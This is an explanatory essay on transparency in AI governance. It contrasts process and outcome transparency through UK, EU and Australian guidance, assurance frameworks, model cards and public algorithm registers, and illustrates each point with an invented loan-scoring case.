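# Process Transparency and Outcome Transparency in AI Governance

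## The difference between process transparency and outcome transparency

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview and which benefit claims to investigate. In AI governance, the rules and practices that organisations and states use to control such systems, "transparency" covers two separate demands. Process transparency means being able to show who designed, approved, tested and ran an AI system, and how. Outcome transparency means being able to explain a specific decision in plain language and show that it was justified.

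An organisation can provide one kind of transparency without the other. A bank might keep a complete record of every test and signature behind its credit system and still send refusal letters that give no reason. Another bank might tell each applicant exactly which figures counted against her, yet not know who chose those figures or why.

### An invented loan refusal

Suppose a lender scores every applicant by a fixed rule:

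Score = 700 − 4 × (debt payments as a percentage of income) + months in current job (at most 60) − 30 × payments missed in the past year

The best possible score is 760, for someone with no debt payments, five years or more in the same job and no missed payments. One applicant spends 45% of her income on debt payments, has held her job for 20 months and missed one payment in the past year. Her score is 700 − 180 + 20 − 30, or 510. The pass mark is 600, so the lender refuses her. A week earlier it was 500, and she would have got the loan with the same score.

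With outcome transparency, the applicant can find out why the lender refused her from her figures, the scoring rule and the pass mark. She would need process transparency to find out who raised the pass mark and on what evidence, because that information isn't in her file.

The rule is deliberately simple. Anyone can recalculate the score by hand, so the model's complexity can't excuse a missing explanation. The two questions still overlap at the pass mark. Any honest answer to the first question must include the number 600, because a score of 510 fails only if the pass mark is higher. The reasons for choosing 600 belong to the second question. A letter that listed her debts, her short time in the job and her missed payment would be accurate, but it would omit the pass mark, which was the only thing that had changed since the week before.

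### Leslie's three tasks

Leslie (2019) draws this distinction in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for public-sector teams from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guide starts from two dictionary senses of "transparent": an object is transparent if one can see through it, and a process is transparent if it is open to inspection and free from secrets, so that people can explain and justify it. Applied to AI, the first sense gives interpretability, the ability to know how and why a model behaved as it did in a particular context. The second gives justifiability, which Leslie applies both to the work that led to a decision and to the decision itself. Process transparency therefore consists of justifying the process, and outcome transparency consists of explaining and justifying the outcome.

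To justify the process, a team has to show the people affected that it attended to ethics, fairness and safety from design to use. Leslie expects the team to show this through records, above all a process log, which is the central record of a project's governance actions, tests and approvals. The log is kept within a framework that assigns each action to a role and a project stage. In the loan case, the log should record who approved the new pass mark, when, and what data persuaded them. Leslie allows a public body to withhold what it has good reason to keep confidential, as well as analysis that would help bad actors game the system.

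Explaining the outcome means showing, in language a non-specialist can follow, how and why the model performed as it did in a particular case. Leslie adds that the explanation must be "socially meaningful", which means translating the model's terms into everyday ones. For example, a lender could tell an applicant "Nearly half of your income already goes on repaying debts" instead of "Your score was 510 and the pass mark is 600." Leslie also wants the explanation to make clear how the factors behind a result can serve as evidence for it, as if a reasoning person had reached the conclusion, so the lender must do more than list them. The lender can easily explain why heavy debt payments are a reason to doubt that someone can take on another loan, but will find it harder to explain why each extra month in a job should be worth exactly one point and why those points should stop at 60.

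The last task, outcome justification, is to use the finished explanation to judge whether the decision meets the criteria that governed the design: ethical permissibility, fairness and safety. A lender would have to add lawfulness. This task is distinct from explanation because a decision can have a clear cause and still be indefensible. Suppose the lender raised the pass mark to 600 after finding that borrowers who scored between 500 and 600 often failed to repay. The lender then has a reason for the refusal. If an employee had instead typed 600 by mistake, the explanation to the applicant would be identical and equally true, but the lender could not defend the refusal. Only the record of the process shows which of these happened, which is why Leslie expects good process transparency to support the justification of outcomes.

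### The ICO and Turing guidance

A year after appearing in a guide for civil servants, the distinction appeared in guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator. In October 2017, an independent review of the UK's AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had recommended that the ICO and the Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining AI decisions (ICO, *Part 2: Explaining AI in practice*). The government gave them the job in April 2018. The resulting guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has separate parts for compliance staff, technical teams and senior managers. It came out in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’ guidance*).

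The most relevant chapter, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, presents explanation as justifying a particular result to the person it affects, and distinguishes two types. Process-based explanations show that the organisation followed good governance and best practice in designing and using the system. Outcome-based explanations clarify the result of a specific decision in everyday language. If a member of staff made the decision with the system's help, the organisation must also explain how and why that person reached their judgement.

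The ICO and Turing guidance includes a weaker form of Leslie's third task, under which an organisation "may also need to confirm" that an outcome meets the criteria it set at the design stage. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a course page that combines Leslie's definition with the ICO's categories, restores the stronger version, in which an adequate explanation will need that confirmation. An organisation that reads only the ICO text could reasonably conclude that good practice requires it to explain the refusal, but that defending the refusal is optional.

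The guidance then names six types of explanation and splits each into a process half and an outcome half.

| Type of explanation | Process-based example | Outcome-based example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the organisation chose a model that people can interpret well enough, given its effects on them | Which factors most influenced this decision, in everyday language |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable at each step from design to use | How this person can ask for a human review, and how long it will take |
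| Data | Where the training data came from and how staff checked its quality | Which data about this person went into the decision, and from what sources |
| Fairness | The results of tests for bias between groups | Whether a similar person of another ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision |
| Safety and performance | How the organisation measures accuracy and watches for changes over time | Assurance that the system ran reliably and securely when it produced this decision |
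| Impact | How the organisation considered effects on individuals and society, and how it will monitor them | What the possible results would mean for this person |

The split between process and outcome is uneven. The ICO and Turing concede that the responsibility type is "in a strict sense, entirely process-based", since it concerns who governs the system. Its outcome column contains advice about whom to contact, what the reviewer will take into account and how the reviewer will present a new decision. This helps someone who has just been refused, but it does not explain the refusal. The impact type also leans towards process, because it mostly concerns forethought. For the safety and performance type, an organisation can show that its system was working properly on the day but, as the ICO accepts, it may be unable to guarantee that the result was accurate for one individual, which inherently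 limits the outcome half.

An organisation doesn't have to supply all six types to every decision recipient, the person a decision is about. It chooses according to the setting, the person and what is at stake. The refused loan applicant would probably want the outcome halves of the rationale and data types first, if only to check that the 45% is correct. If it is, she may well ask next about the pass mark, and for that she needs the process half of the responsibility type and some account of the evidence.

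The guidance has never been binding; by its own description, it sets out good practice and is not a statutory code under the Data Protection Act 2018. It also dates from 2020 and has fallen behind the law. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, and the ICO marked the guidance as under review. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that, on 5 February 2026, four more permissive articles introduced by the Act replaced Article 22 of the UK's general data protection regulation, which governed wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

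Regulations in force from 12 May 2026 oblige the UK's data protection regulator to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, according to *Automated decision-making* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Burges Salmon. On 2 November, Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* still carried an article on what to expect from the code. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). These changes do not withdraw the 2020 guidance. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator's call for evidence, published on 8 October 2026, lists it among the existing guidance on which the regulator is building.

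### Other meanings of "process" and "outcome"

Other writers on AI transparency use the same two terms but distinguish them differently, so readers can easily think that two texts agree or disagree when they are about different questions.

Leslie and the ICO use "outcome" to mean a single decision, such as the refusal of one applicant. Stefan Buijsman (2024), in *Transparency for AI systems*, uses the term more broadly. He is concerned with what a wide public needs to know before it can accept that an organisation is using a system legitimately and responsibly, and the outcome-based approaches he discusses report measured results for the whole system. For the lender, these would be figures such as the share of approved borrowers who repay, or the refusal rates for women and men. Buijsman argues that process-based approaches fail because knowing how developers built a system is not enough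 to predict its properties. The alternative he has in mind is better information about the system, which a letter to the applicant about her debts would not provide.

Even the ICO and Turing guidance uses "outcome" in the wider sense in the term "outcome fairness", which means that a system has no discriminatory effects on the people it affects. That is a fact about many decisions. Yet the guidance classes the results of fairness testing and the overall accuracy rate from the testing stage as process-based explanation. The lender's refusal rates for women and men would therefore be process information under the ICO guidance and outcome information under Buijsman's definition.

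The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), worked with the Turing Institute on a framework for transparency in financial services. It draws a different distinction, between process-related and model-related information. Process-related information covers how people developed the system and how they use it, including the fact that a firm is using AI at all. Model-related information covers the model's inner workings, including its code and anything else that helps explain how inputs relate to outputs. The framework has no "outcome" category. The framework's practical tool is a matrix in which a firm sets out, for each use of AI, who should get which information and why.

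Ostmann and Dorobantu, two researchers at the institute, took this contrast further in 2021. PyKale's *Process transparency*, a page from a machine-learning course, sets out their scheme, in which process information is everything about a system's design, development and use apart from its logic. It comes at four levels. For the lender's change of pass mark, these are the substance (the repayment data that staff looked at), the procedure (the steps by which they settled on 600), the governance (who oversaw and answers for the change) and adherence to norms (whether the change complied with any relevant standard).

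Ostmann and Dorobantu also use a loan decision as an example, and hold that a complete understanding of it requires both kinds of information. Their position resembles the ICO's, but they classify the information differently. They treat the applicant's 45% as process information because it is an input and not part of the system's logic, whereas the ICO places the data behind a particular person's result in the outcome-based half of the data explanation. They count the scoring rule as logic, while the ICO treats it as material for an outcome-based rationale. Under Ostmann and Dorobantu's definition, the pass mark is part of the logic if the system's output is the refusal, but not if the output is the score. The classification of source code also varies, since the FCA and Turing framework counts it as model-related and the later scheme lists it under the substance of the process.

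These versions of the distinction differ mostly in purpose. Leslie's suits a person who wants to understand or contest a single decision. The division between logic and process suits a firm deciding which documents to show to whom, and Buijsman's suits a public deciding whether to accept a system at all. Using one version for another's purpose can mislead people. A lender that publishes its error rates and calls this "outcome transparency" may be right in Buijsman's sense, but a refused applicant still has no reason for her refusal.

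### AI assurance

Much of the work of checking and demonstrating these things is called AI assurance, a term that began in accountancy and was later used in fields such as cyber security and quality management. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system functions, along with documents about its design and management. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in technical standards. Communicating means sharing the findings in a report, on a dashboard or, eventually, through a certificate.

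The techniques on the government's list range from broad to exact. Risk assessments and impact assessments deal with effects that are hard to quantify. A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, and a compliance audit checks adherence to internal policies and the law. A conformity assessment shows that a product meets the relevant requirements before it is sold. Formal verification, the most exact technique, often uses mathematical proof to show that a system satisfies a given specification.

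The UK government uses "outcome" in yet another sense when it describes its approach to AI regulation as outcomes-based. These outcomes are goals that every AI system should achieve, such as safety and fairness, rather than single decisions or test results, though test results may show whether a system has achieved them.

Assurance mostly concerns the system and the organisation behind it. If a lender raised its pass mark from 500 to 600 and commissioned a bias audit of the change, the auditors could compare refusals at the two marks and find out whether the change had fallen harder on one group than another. The audit would be good evidence about the lender's process, and it might later help to justify or condemn the lender's refusal of a particular applicant. That applicant would still need someone to tell her that she scored 510, what lowered her score, and that she needed 600.

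## Who is responsible at each stage of an AI project

A lender can show who raised its pass mark, and on what evidence, only if it decided beforehand who must approve such a change and what they must write down. The process-based governance framework that Leslie describes covers both by tying each governance action, such as a bias test or a sign-off, to a role, a project stage, a time limit and a record.

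Leslie gives two reasons why AI projects need such a plan. First, a statistical model can't be held accountable for a bad decision as a loan officer can, so a person has to answer for what it produces. Second, choosing that person is hard because an AI project involves managers, technical staff, data suppliers, policy experts and the front-line staff who use the result. Leslie therefore calls for "a continuous chain of human responsibility" from the first design work to the individual decision.

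### The four parts of the framework

The framework names the roles involved in each governance action. Otherwise, nobody may be responsible for a task that everyone considers important. At the lender, the analysts and compliance staff might each assume that the other group had compared refusals for women and men. Naming roles also lets the lender make sure that the person who proposes a change isn't the only person who checks it.

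Tying each action to a stage prevents checks from coming too late to change anything. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a large private firm that built an AI tool for tagging business documents. Its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI and went ahead with little evidence that the tool would work. Nobody adequately consulted the employees meant to use it. One of the designers called it "building something that no one was asking for." The tool did badly in testing and was never deployed. Talking to those employees at the planning stage might have saved the firm the expense.

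Time limits prevent a single approval from lasting indefinitely. Leslie sets them mainly through the stakeholder impact assessment, a set of questions about how a system might affect people. The team completes the assessment when formulating the problem, then revisits it before launch and while the system is in use. Before launch, the team must also set dates for the next reassessment and for a public consultation before it. The more the system could affect people, the sooner the reassessment should take place. The reassessment form has a space for the date of the following one, so nobody has to remember to schedule it.

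Logging protocols specify who records what in the process log, and when, so that the organisation doesn't have to rely on memory. Kim and colleagues found that staff had changed during both projects they examined. Three successive teams had worked on one of them, a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and one user struggled to answer questions about work done long before.

Leslie doesn't expect every project to do all this with equal thoroughness. A spam filter needs less oversight than a system that looks for cancer in blood samples.

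### From planning to retirement

A later workbook for civil servants in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) divides a project into twelve stages, grouped into design, development and deployment, and describes the work at each stage. Kim and colleagues' framework is useful for identifying the people involved, whom it divides into six roles. Leaders set the goals, designers turn them into a technical problem, and developers prepare data and train models. Deployers test the model outside the laboratory and fit it into existing work, and end-users act on its output. Impacted communities are the decision recipients and anyone who speaks for them.

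During planning, leaders decide whether to build a system, given the existing data, money and processes. Designers then define what the system will predict. A lender that wants to predict "failure to repay" has to decide whether that means one late instalment or a complete default, and its choice affects who looks like a bad risk. Someone outside the design team, such as a compliance officer, should check the definition. Before anyone collects data, the project should have a written purpose, a definition of what the system will predict and a first impact assessment. Developers then obtain the data and look for gaps, odd values and imbalances. They need a record of where the data came from and a check by someone who knows the people the data describe.

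In the development phase, developers clean the data, choose a type of model and train it. The workbook suggests using about 60% of the data for training, 20% for testing and 20% for validation, so the team can judge the model on cases it hasn't seen. A person who didn't build the model should check the results. Before launch, the team should produce a report with the performance figures, an account of how it built the model and an updated impact assessment.

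Leaders decide whether to launch the system, and deployers put it into service. Staff need training before they use it. According to the workbook, they should understand the system's logic, be able to explain its decisions in plain language and judge its outputs independently. Someone must then monitor the system and have the authority to withdraw it. If it becomes less accurate, the team may go back to choosing and training a model, but bigger changes may require the team to retire it and start again from planning.

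The stages are less orderly in practice. Leslie and colleagues say they blend into one another, and people in both of Kim and colleagues' test projects reported returning to earlier stages. A plan therefore has to specify which later events reopen an earlier decision.

### Where the change of pass mark needed approval

Such a plan could easily miss the lender's move from 500 to 600, because nobody rebuilt the model or changed its formula. The person who typed the new number may have thought of it as a setting. But an applicant with 20 months in her job and no missed payments could get a loan at the old cutoff while spending up to 55% of her income on debt payments, and the new cutoff lowers that limit to 30%.

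Under the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), risks may need re-evaluation when a significant change occurs at any phase of a system's life. A change that nearly halves the debt an applicant can carry is surely significant, even if it takes only a second to make.

Kim and colleagues provide a grid for recording which roles are involved at each stage, but leave the cells blank because responsibilities differ between systems. The lender could fill in its own grid like this.

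| Stage | Who decides | Who checks | What the move from 500 to 600 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and defining the problem | Head of lending | Compliance officer | Approval to seek a higher mark, after looking at losses and at alternatives such as smaller loans |
| Data | Lead analyst | Data manager | A check that repayment records for borrowers who scored between 500 and 600 were complete |
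| Building the model | Lead analyst | Second analyst | Nothing, because the formula stayed the same |
| Testing | Head of model risk | Compliance officer | Approval of a test comparing repayments, and refusals by group, at both marks |
| Launch | Head of lending | Head of model risk | Approval of the number 600 and its start date, and a check that staff had entered the right number |
| Use and monitoring | Operations manager | Internal auditor | A review of refusals, complaints and repayments after six months |
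| Replacement or retirement | Head of lending | Internal auditor | Safe keeping of the evidence for both marks |

The change needed approval at three points. The head of lending was responsible for two of the approvals but couldn't approve the test, because she had wanted the change. The check at launch would catch the error if an employee had typed 600 by mistake. The six-month review would do little to help the applicant who scored 510, because the lender refused her within a week of the change, so she needs somewhere to send a complaint before then.

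### How assurance frameworks assign responsibility

Australia's federal, state and territory governments jointly published their framework in June 2024. Its five "cornerstones" are governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. Under the governance cornerstone, the business or policy area should drive the use of AI, with technologists in support. For the lender, this means the head of lending is responsible for the pass mark, even if only the analysts know how to change it.

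The framework also includes four accountability practices. Governments should establish clear roles and lines of accountability, including for senior leaders, and train staff to understand their duties and the system's limits. They should encourage staff to raise concerns and make sure those concerns reach the right person. They should also avoid relying too heavily on AI, because they remain responsible for everything it produces. These practices are sound but general. The Australian Government left each jurisdiction to write its own detailed policies, so an agency can endorse all four practices without having decided who approves what.

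The UK's *AI Management Essentials tool* is a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations. GOV.UK lists it as a consultation outcome, last updated on 6 February 2026. Its ten sections cover internal processes, risk management and communication. Organisations say whether their AI policy identifies clear roles and responsibilities, whether they have decided who will deal with concerns staff escalate, and whether they have defined conditions under which they would stop using a system.

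The questionnaire is quick to complete, but it is a weak test of responsibility. The lender could truthfully answer "yes" to the question about roles even if its policy did not cover pass marks. The organisations that most need to think about these questions also skip them. One with no AI policy skips the question about roles, and one with no way to report problems skips the question about who handles them.

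Kim and colleagues designed their framework for outside assessors, who they hoped would have fewer conflicts of interest than an organisation's own staff. The assessor identifies a named person for each role, interviews them from a prepared script, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a "maturity matrix" to grade the work at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The process and its outcomes are graded separately, but "outcomes" here means things like how well the system fits the business, rather than single decisions. Finally, the assessor writes a report that recommends improvements and gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for systems that the assessor couldn't get enough access to evaluate.

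The researchers tried the framework on the document-tagging tool, interviewing four people, and on the housing system, interviewing seven. The interviews revealed problems. For instance, one user of the housing system wanted to know how the model affected people further along but had no way of finding out. Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also assessed the framework. Most thought it comprehensive and usable, but one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

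These are early results. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and the experts based their views on a ten-minute presentation. In the two trials, the researchers collected no data, performance figures or documents from the systems, so they tested the interviews much more than the grading of outcomes. They also interviewed nobody from the affected communities. The accountancy firm PwC sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work. Still, the trials are good evidence that asking people in each role the same kinds of questions can expose gaps the organisation had missed.

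In the European Union, a standard with legal weight, EN 18286, now covers the allocation of roles. It sets requirements for a quality management system, the policies and procedures an AI provider uses to keep its products in line with the EU's AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the European Commission published its decision in the EU's Official Journal. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from CEN-CENELEC, the bodies that wrote the standard, presents it as a clearer way for providers of high-risk systems to show that they meet the requirements in Article 17 of the Act.

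The Act presumes that high-risk systems which conform to a harmonised standard published in the Journal meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, this was the only harmonised standard under the Act so far. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and were still developing the rest. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.

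The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has separate clauses on roles and authorities, the supply chain, and changes to AI systems. A lender that treated its pass mark as part of the system would have to follow the clause on changes when it changed that mark. The standard is for providers, including, according to the draft's introduction, companies that build a system for their own use. A lender that buys its scoring system depends on the seller's quality management.

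### Many hands

Even a well-run project can harm people without anyone having done much wrong. Writers on computing call this the problem of "many hands", a phrase they associate with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it may be impossible to find one who contributed enough to be blamed.

The lender's formula could easily produce such a case. Suppose an analyst awarded a point for each month in a job because long-serving employees had repaid more reliably. While the pass mark was 500, these points rarely changed the result. A new employee with no missed payments could spend half her income on debt payments and still pass. With the pass mark at 600, her limit falls to 25%, while someone with five years in the same job can spend up to 40%. Parents who return to work after caring for children start again at zero months, and the lender may now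 refuse many of them.

The analyst had evidence for the points, and the manager who proposed 600 had evidence of losses. The tester compared repayments at the two marks but didn't look at returning parents. The head of lending signed the proposal after it passed that test. None of them intended the result, and each could point to somebody else's part in it.

Dividing a project into stages could make this worse, because each person can say that her own stage was in order. The lender therefore needs someone who answers for the combined effect. In the table, the head of model risk compares refusals by group at both marks, which would show the effect of the job points and the pass mark together. She might still not think of returning parents as a group. If she didn't, the records should at least show which test was missing, and the head of lending would have to explain the gap, correct it and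 reconsider the refusals, even if she was not personally to blame.

In a small team, one person may hold several roles. Three of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed about the housing system were each its designer, developer and deployer. With so few people involved, it is easier to find out who did what, but there may be nobody left to check the work independently.

### When the vendor withholds information

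Suppose instead that the lender had bought its scoring system from a vendor that supplied each score but kept the formula secret. The lender could tell the applicant that she scored 510 and needed 600, but not why she scored 510. It would also have trouble defending the pass mark. If the vendor doubled the penalty for a missed payment from 30 points to 60, her score would fall to 480 and she would fail even at the old mark of 500. The lender would not have approved that change and might not know about it.

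The lender can best deal with this before signing the contract, while it can still choose another vendor. Under the Australian framework, governments should consider contract terms that set out who is accountable for what, what relevant information they can access, and what proof of performance the vendor must supply throughout the system's life. They should also consider whether the vendor can support a review after an incident or complaint. The UK tool similarly includes questions on whether an organisation requests and receives documents from its suppliers, and whether it investigates the data behind systems it buys, for example by reviewing the developer's bias audits.

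If the vendor still refuses, the lender has to decide whether it can responsibly use the product, since it remains responsible for the loan applications it rejects. The Australian framework allows an agency to use a system it can't fully explain if it weighs the benefits against this limitation, records its reasons and applies closer oversight. Under Kim and colleagues' lowest grade, inadequate access counts as a finding in itself, which seems right.

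Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, examined a real purchase of this kind before the system went into use. A municipality was considering an AI recruitment tool that interviewed candidates by chat, scored their answers and ranked them. Software scored most candidates, but the vendor sent a minority to outsourced human scorers. The vendor's documentation described how it chose these candidates, but the recruiter's screen didn't identify them. The human scorers took a candidate's earlier answers into account, while the software scored each answer separately, so two candidates could have the same total for quite different reasons.

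### Getting a question to someone who can answer it

Brännström and colleagues use the case to argue for a different definition of transparency. They call a system transparent to a role if the person in that role can get answers to the questions that their rights and duties give them reason to ask. To get those answers, the person needs to know how the process works and, for questions about a particular case, to see what happened in it.

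A rejected candidate who appeals knows what they wrote but can't see how the tool scored it. The official who hears the appeal can see the answers and the scores. If a long run of competent answers all received low marks, the official can tell that something is odd, but can't tell whether a person or the software did the scoring, or how the software arrived at its marks. The vendor has at least part of this information, but the official has no way of getting it.

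The researchers listed the questions that people in five roles would need to ask and worked out which ones each person could answer. They compared the municipality's existing process with three ways of adding the tool. The results depended heavily on how much work the tool took over. If it only filtered out candidates who lacked mandatory qualifications, people could answer about as many questions as before. If it also replaced the first round of human scoring, the HR manager could no longer trace where candidates' personal data went, because the scorers were undisclosed. In the most automated version, no human saw the candidates the tool ranked below a cut-off, so the recruiter couldn't determine whether they met the criteria, and the hiring manager couldn't properly take responsibility for rejecting them.

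The old process also had faults. Recruiters and managers chose their shortlist in informal meetings and recorded little beyond personal notes and rough scores, so the HR manager couldn't reconstruct a decision from the records. The tool would have improved this slightly, since it kept each candidate's answers and scores.

The loan applicant could have the same problem. Suppose she telephones to ask why the pass mark is 600. The person who answers can see her score and the pass mark but not the reasons for it, and the question never reaches the head of lending, who knows them. Both employees are doing the jobs listed in the lender's table, but the applicant still gets no answer. The lender needs a way to send questions about the pass mark to the head of lending or someone else who can read the evidence, and it needs to decide who replies.

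### Roles that exist only on paper

A lender could fill in every cell of its table without changing how it works. The head of model risk might sign whatever she receives because she has no time to read it, or because nobody would listen if she objected. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may use assurance for "performative compliance", following procedures only to look responsible. Brännström and colleagues add that a human overseer may have all the necessary information but no practical power to act on it, which leaves responsibility "formally assigned but practically unexercisable."

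The objection is correct about names on their own, but an outsider can find out whether the person named actually performs the role. Kim and colleagues' interviewers ask people to describe their responsibilities at each stage and what they used to carry them out. They can also ask leaders what would cause them to shut the system down. At the lender, an assessor could ask the head of model risk when she last refused or delayed a change. The assessor could also check whether she approved the test before the new mark took effect, because an approval signed a week later was a formality.

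The recruitment case offers some evidence that this kind of questioning leads to changes. After the assessment, the municipality introduced new routines for recording informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which candidates its human scorers had assessed. But this is only one case, the municipality had agreed to be examined, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment. Kim and colleagues suggest that regularly publishing assurance reports might put pressure on organisations that would rather not be examined, but they haven't tested the idea.

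## Documents that describe the system, and public registers

An assessor can interview the people who built and run an AI system, but nearly everyone else has to rely on what those people wrote down. A datasheet describes the data, a model card describes the trained model, and an impact assessment covers the system's likely effects on people. The technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires covers the whole system. Many governments also publish shorter descriptions of their systems in public registers.

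### Four documents and what they contain

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. A dataset's creators explain why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it and who will maintain it. They should write most of this as they go, because they may forget it later. The main readers are developers deciding whether to train a model on the data.

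A datasheet would expose an important gap in the lender's data. While the pass mark was 500, the lender made no loans to people who scored lower, so it doesn't know how many of them would have repaid. Raising the mark to 600 widens the gap, because the lender will no longer collect repayment records for new applicants who score between 500 and 600, and will find it hard to check later whether they are still as risky as it thought.

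Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards a year after datasheets. A developer writes one after testing a model, for people who may want to use it. The card covers the model's intended use, training and test data, limits, and performance overall and for different groups. It also covers the decision threshold, so the lender's card should show the pass mark of 600 and how well it separates people who repay from people who don't.

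Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The organisation describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that use high-risk systems to judge creditworthiness. They must record whom the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. At the lender, this is the document most likely to mention parents returning to work, who lose out because the system gives points for time in a job.

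The longest of the four is the technical documentation listed in Annex IV of the AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system must write it before the system goes on the market or into service, keep it up to date, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. It begins with the system's purpose, versions and instructions for use. The part on development covers the system's logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, human oversight, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also describe the system's accuracy overall and for particular groups, its known limits, how risks are managed, any changes over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it in use.

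If the lender treated its pass mark as a design choice, this file should contain its reasons for choosing 600. But the lender might not need such a file. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato note in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) that the European Commission's guidelines give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods outside the Act's definition of AI. The lender's rule is simpler than either. A scoring rule that decides who gets a loan or a benefit could therefore do serious harm without falling under the Act.

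| Document | Who writes it, and when | Main readers | Question it would answer about the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Whoever assembles the data, during collection | Developers | Whose repayment records did the analysts use, and who is missing? |
| Model card | The developer, after testing | Organisations that may use the model | How often do people who score 600 or more fail to repay? |
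| Impact assessment | The organisation using the system, before launch and at each review | Managers and regulators | Which applicants could the new pass mark harm? |
| Annex IV documentation | The provider, before sale or use, with later updates | Regulators | Why did the lender choose 600, and who signed the test reports? |

The applicant couldn't learn from any of these documents why the lender refused her. They describe the system, so they don't include her 45%, her 20 months or her missed payment. If the model card included the formula, she could work out her own score, but only because the formula is simple. She still couldn't check whether the lender had used the right figures.

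### How complete the documents are

In practice, developers leave out much of what a model card should contain. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements from 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics, three templates for documenting AI and three earlier studies of model cards. The requirements range from explaining the quality of the training data to naming who is legally responsible. They then compared ten real cards with these requirements. They picked five at random from 22 that the earlier studies had praised, and five from the 30 models trending in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

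Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending ones covered 11. All ten had some information on the quality of the data, training or results, and referred readers to further documentation. Only one reported on an audit. The cards had almost nothing on fairness, and none covered how to explain the model's predictions.

Developers aren't wholly to blame for this, because the original model card template covers only 20 of the requirements. A developer could complete every part of it and still omit more than half of them. Ten cards is a small sample, and the models handled language, speech or images, so the results may not apply to credit models. The figures probably overstate how much a typical card covers, because half the cards came from a group that other researchers had recommended, and a requirement counted as covered if just one card in five met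 it.

### Whether people can use them

Even a complete model card doesn't help people who have never heard of model cards. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI, which produces text or images, between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample included 250 ordinary users, 94 people who built AI systems or products, and 56 who worked on AI policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, privacy policies and public documentation, and said whether a tool they used offered each one. The researchers put importance and availability on the same scale of 0 to 100 and calculated the difference.

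The average gap was about 35 points for ordinary users, a little over 20 for policymakers and under 20 for builders. The groups rated most features about equally important, so their gaps differed mainly because they had different views of what was available. Among ordinary users, 28% said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 53% of builders. 32% of ordinary users had heard of model cards, compared with 76% of builders.

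All three groups mostly wanted to know whether they could trust an answer and what would happen to their personal data. Users' other priorities depended on the task. For an everyday question, 12% of users put a statement of the system's limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44% for a question about health.

The survey measured what people believed was available, which may differ from what companies had published. Almost a quarter of respondents couldn't say whether public documentation existed, and the researchers left them out of that calculation. They also recruited policymakers mainly through their own networks. Still, the finding probably overstates awareness among people like the loan applicant. A chatbot user has chosen a product and can look it up, but the applicant may not know which system scored her.

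### Public registers

A register lets people find out that a system exists before they have a reason to complain about it. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers in September 2020. By spring 2024, the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, had found 69 active repositories to analyse in *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector*.

These registers differ greatly in the information they cover. Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records from national and international sources in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, looking for 23 kinds of information. The US inventory had fields for 21 of them, but on average agencies had filled in only 55% of the available fields. Argentina's and Singapore's inventories had every field filled in, but they had only five and eight fields respectively, so a high completion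 rate may mean only that a government asked for little information.

The UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with the public directly. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives the example of a model that scores people to help a department decide whether they qualify for benefits, so a public lender's scoring model would probably need a record.

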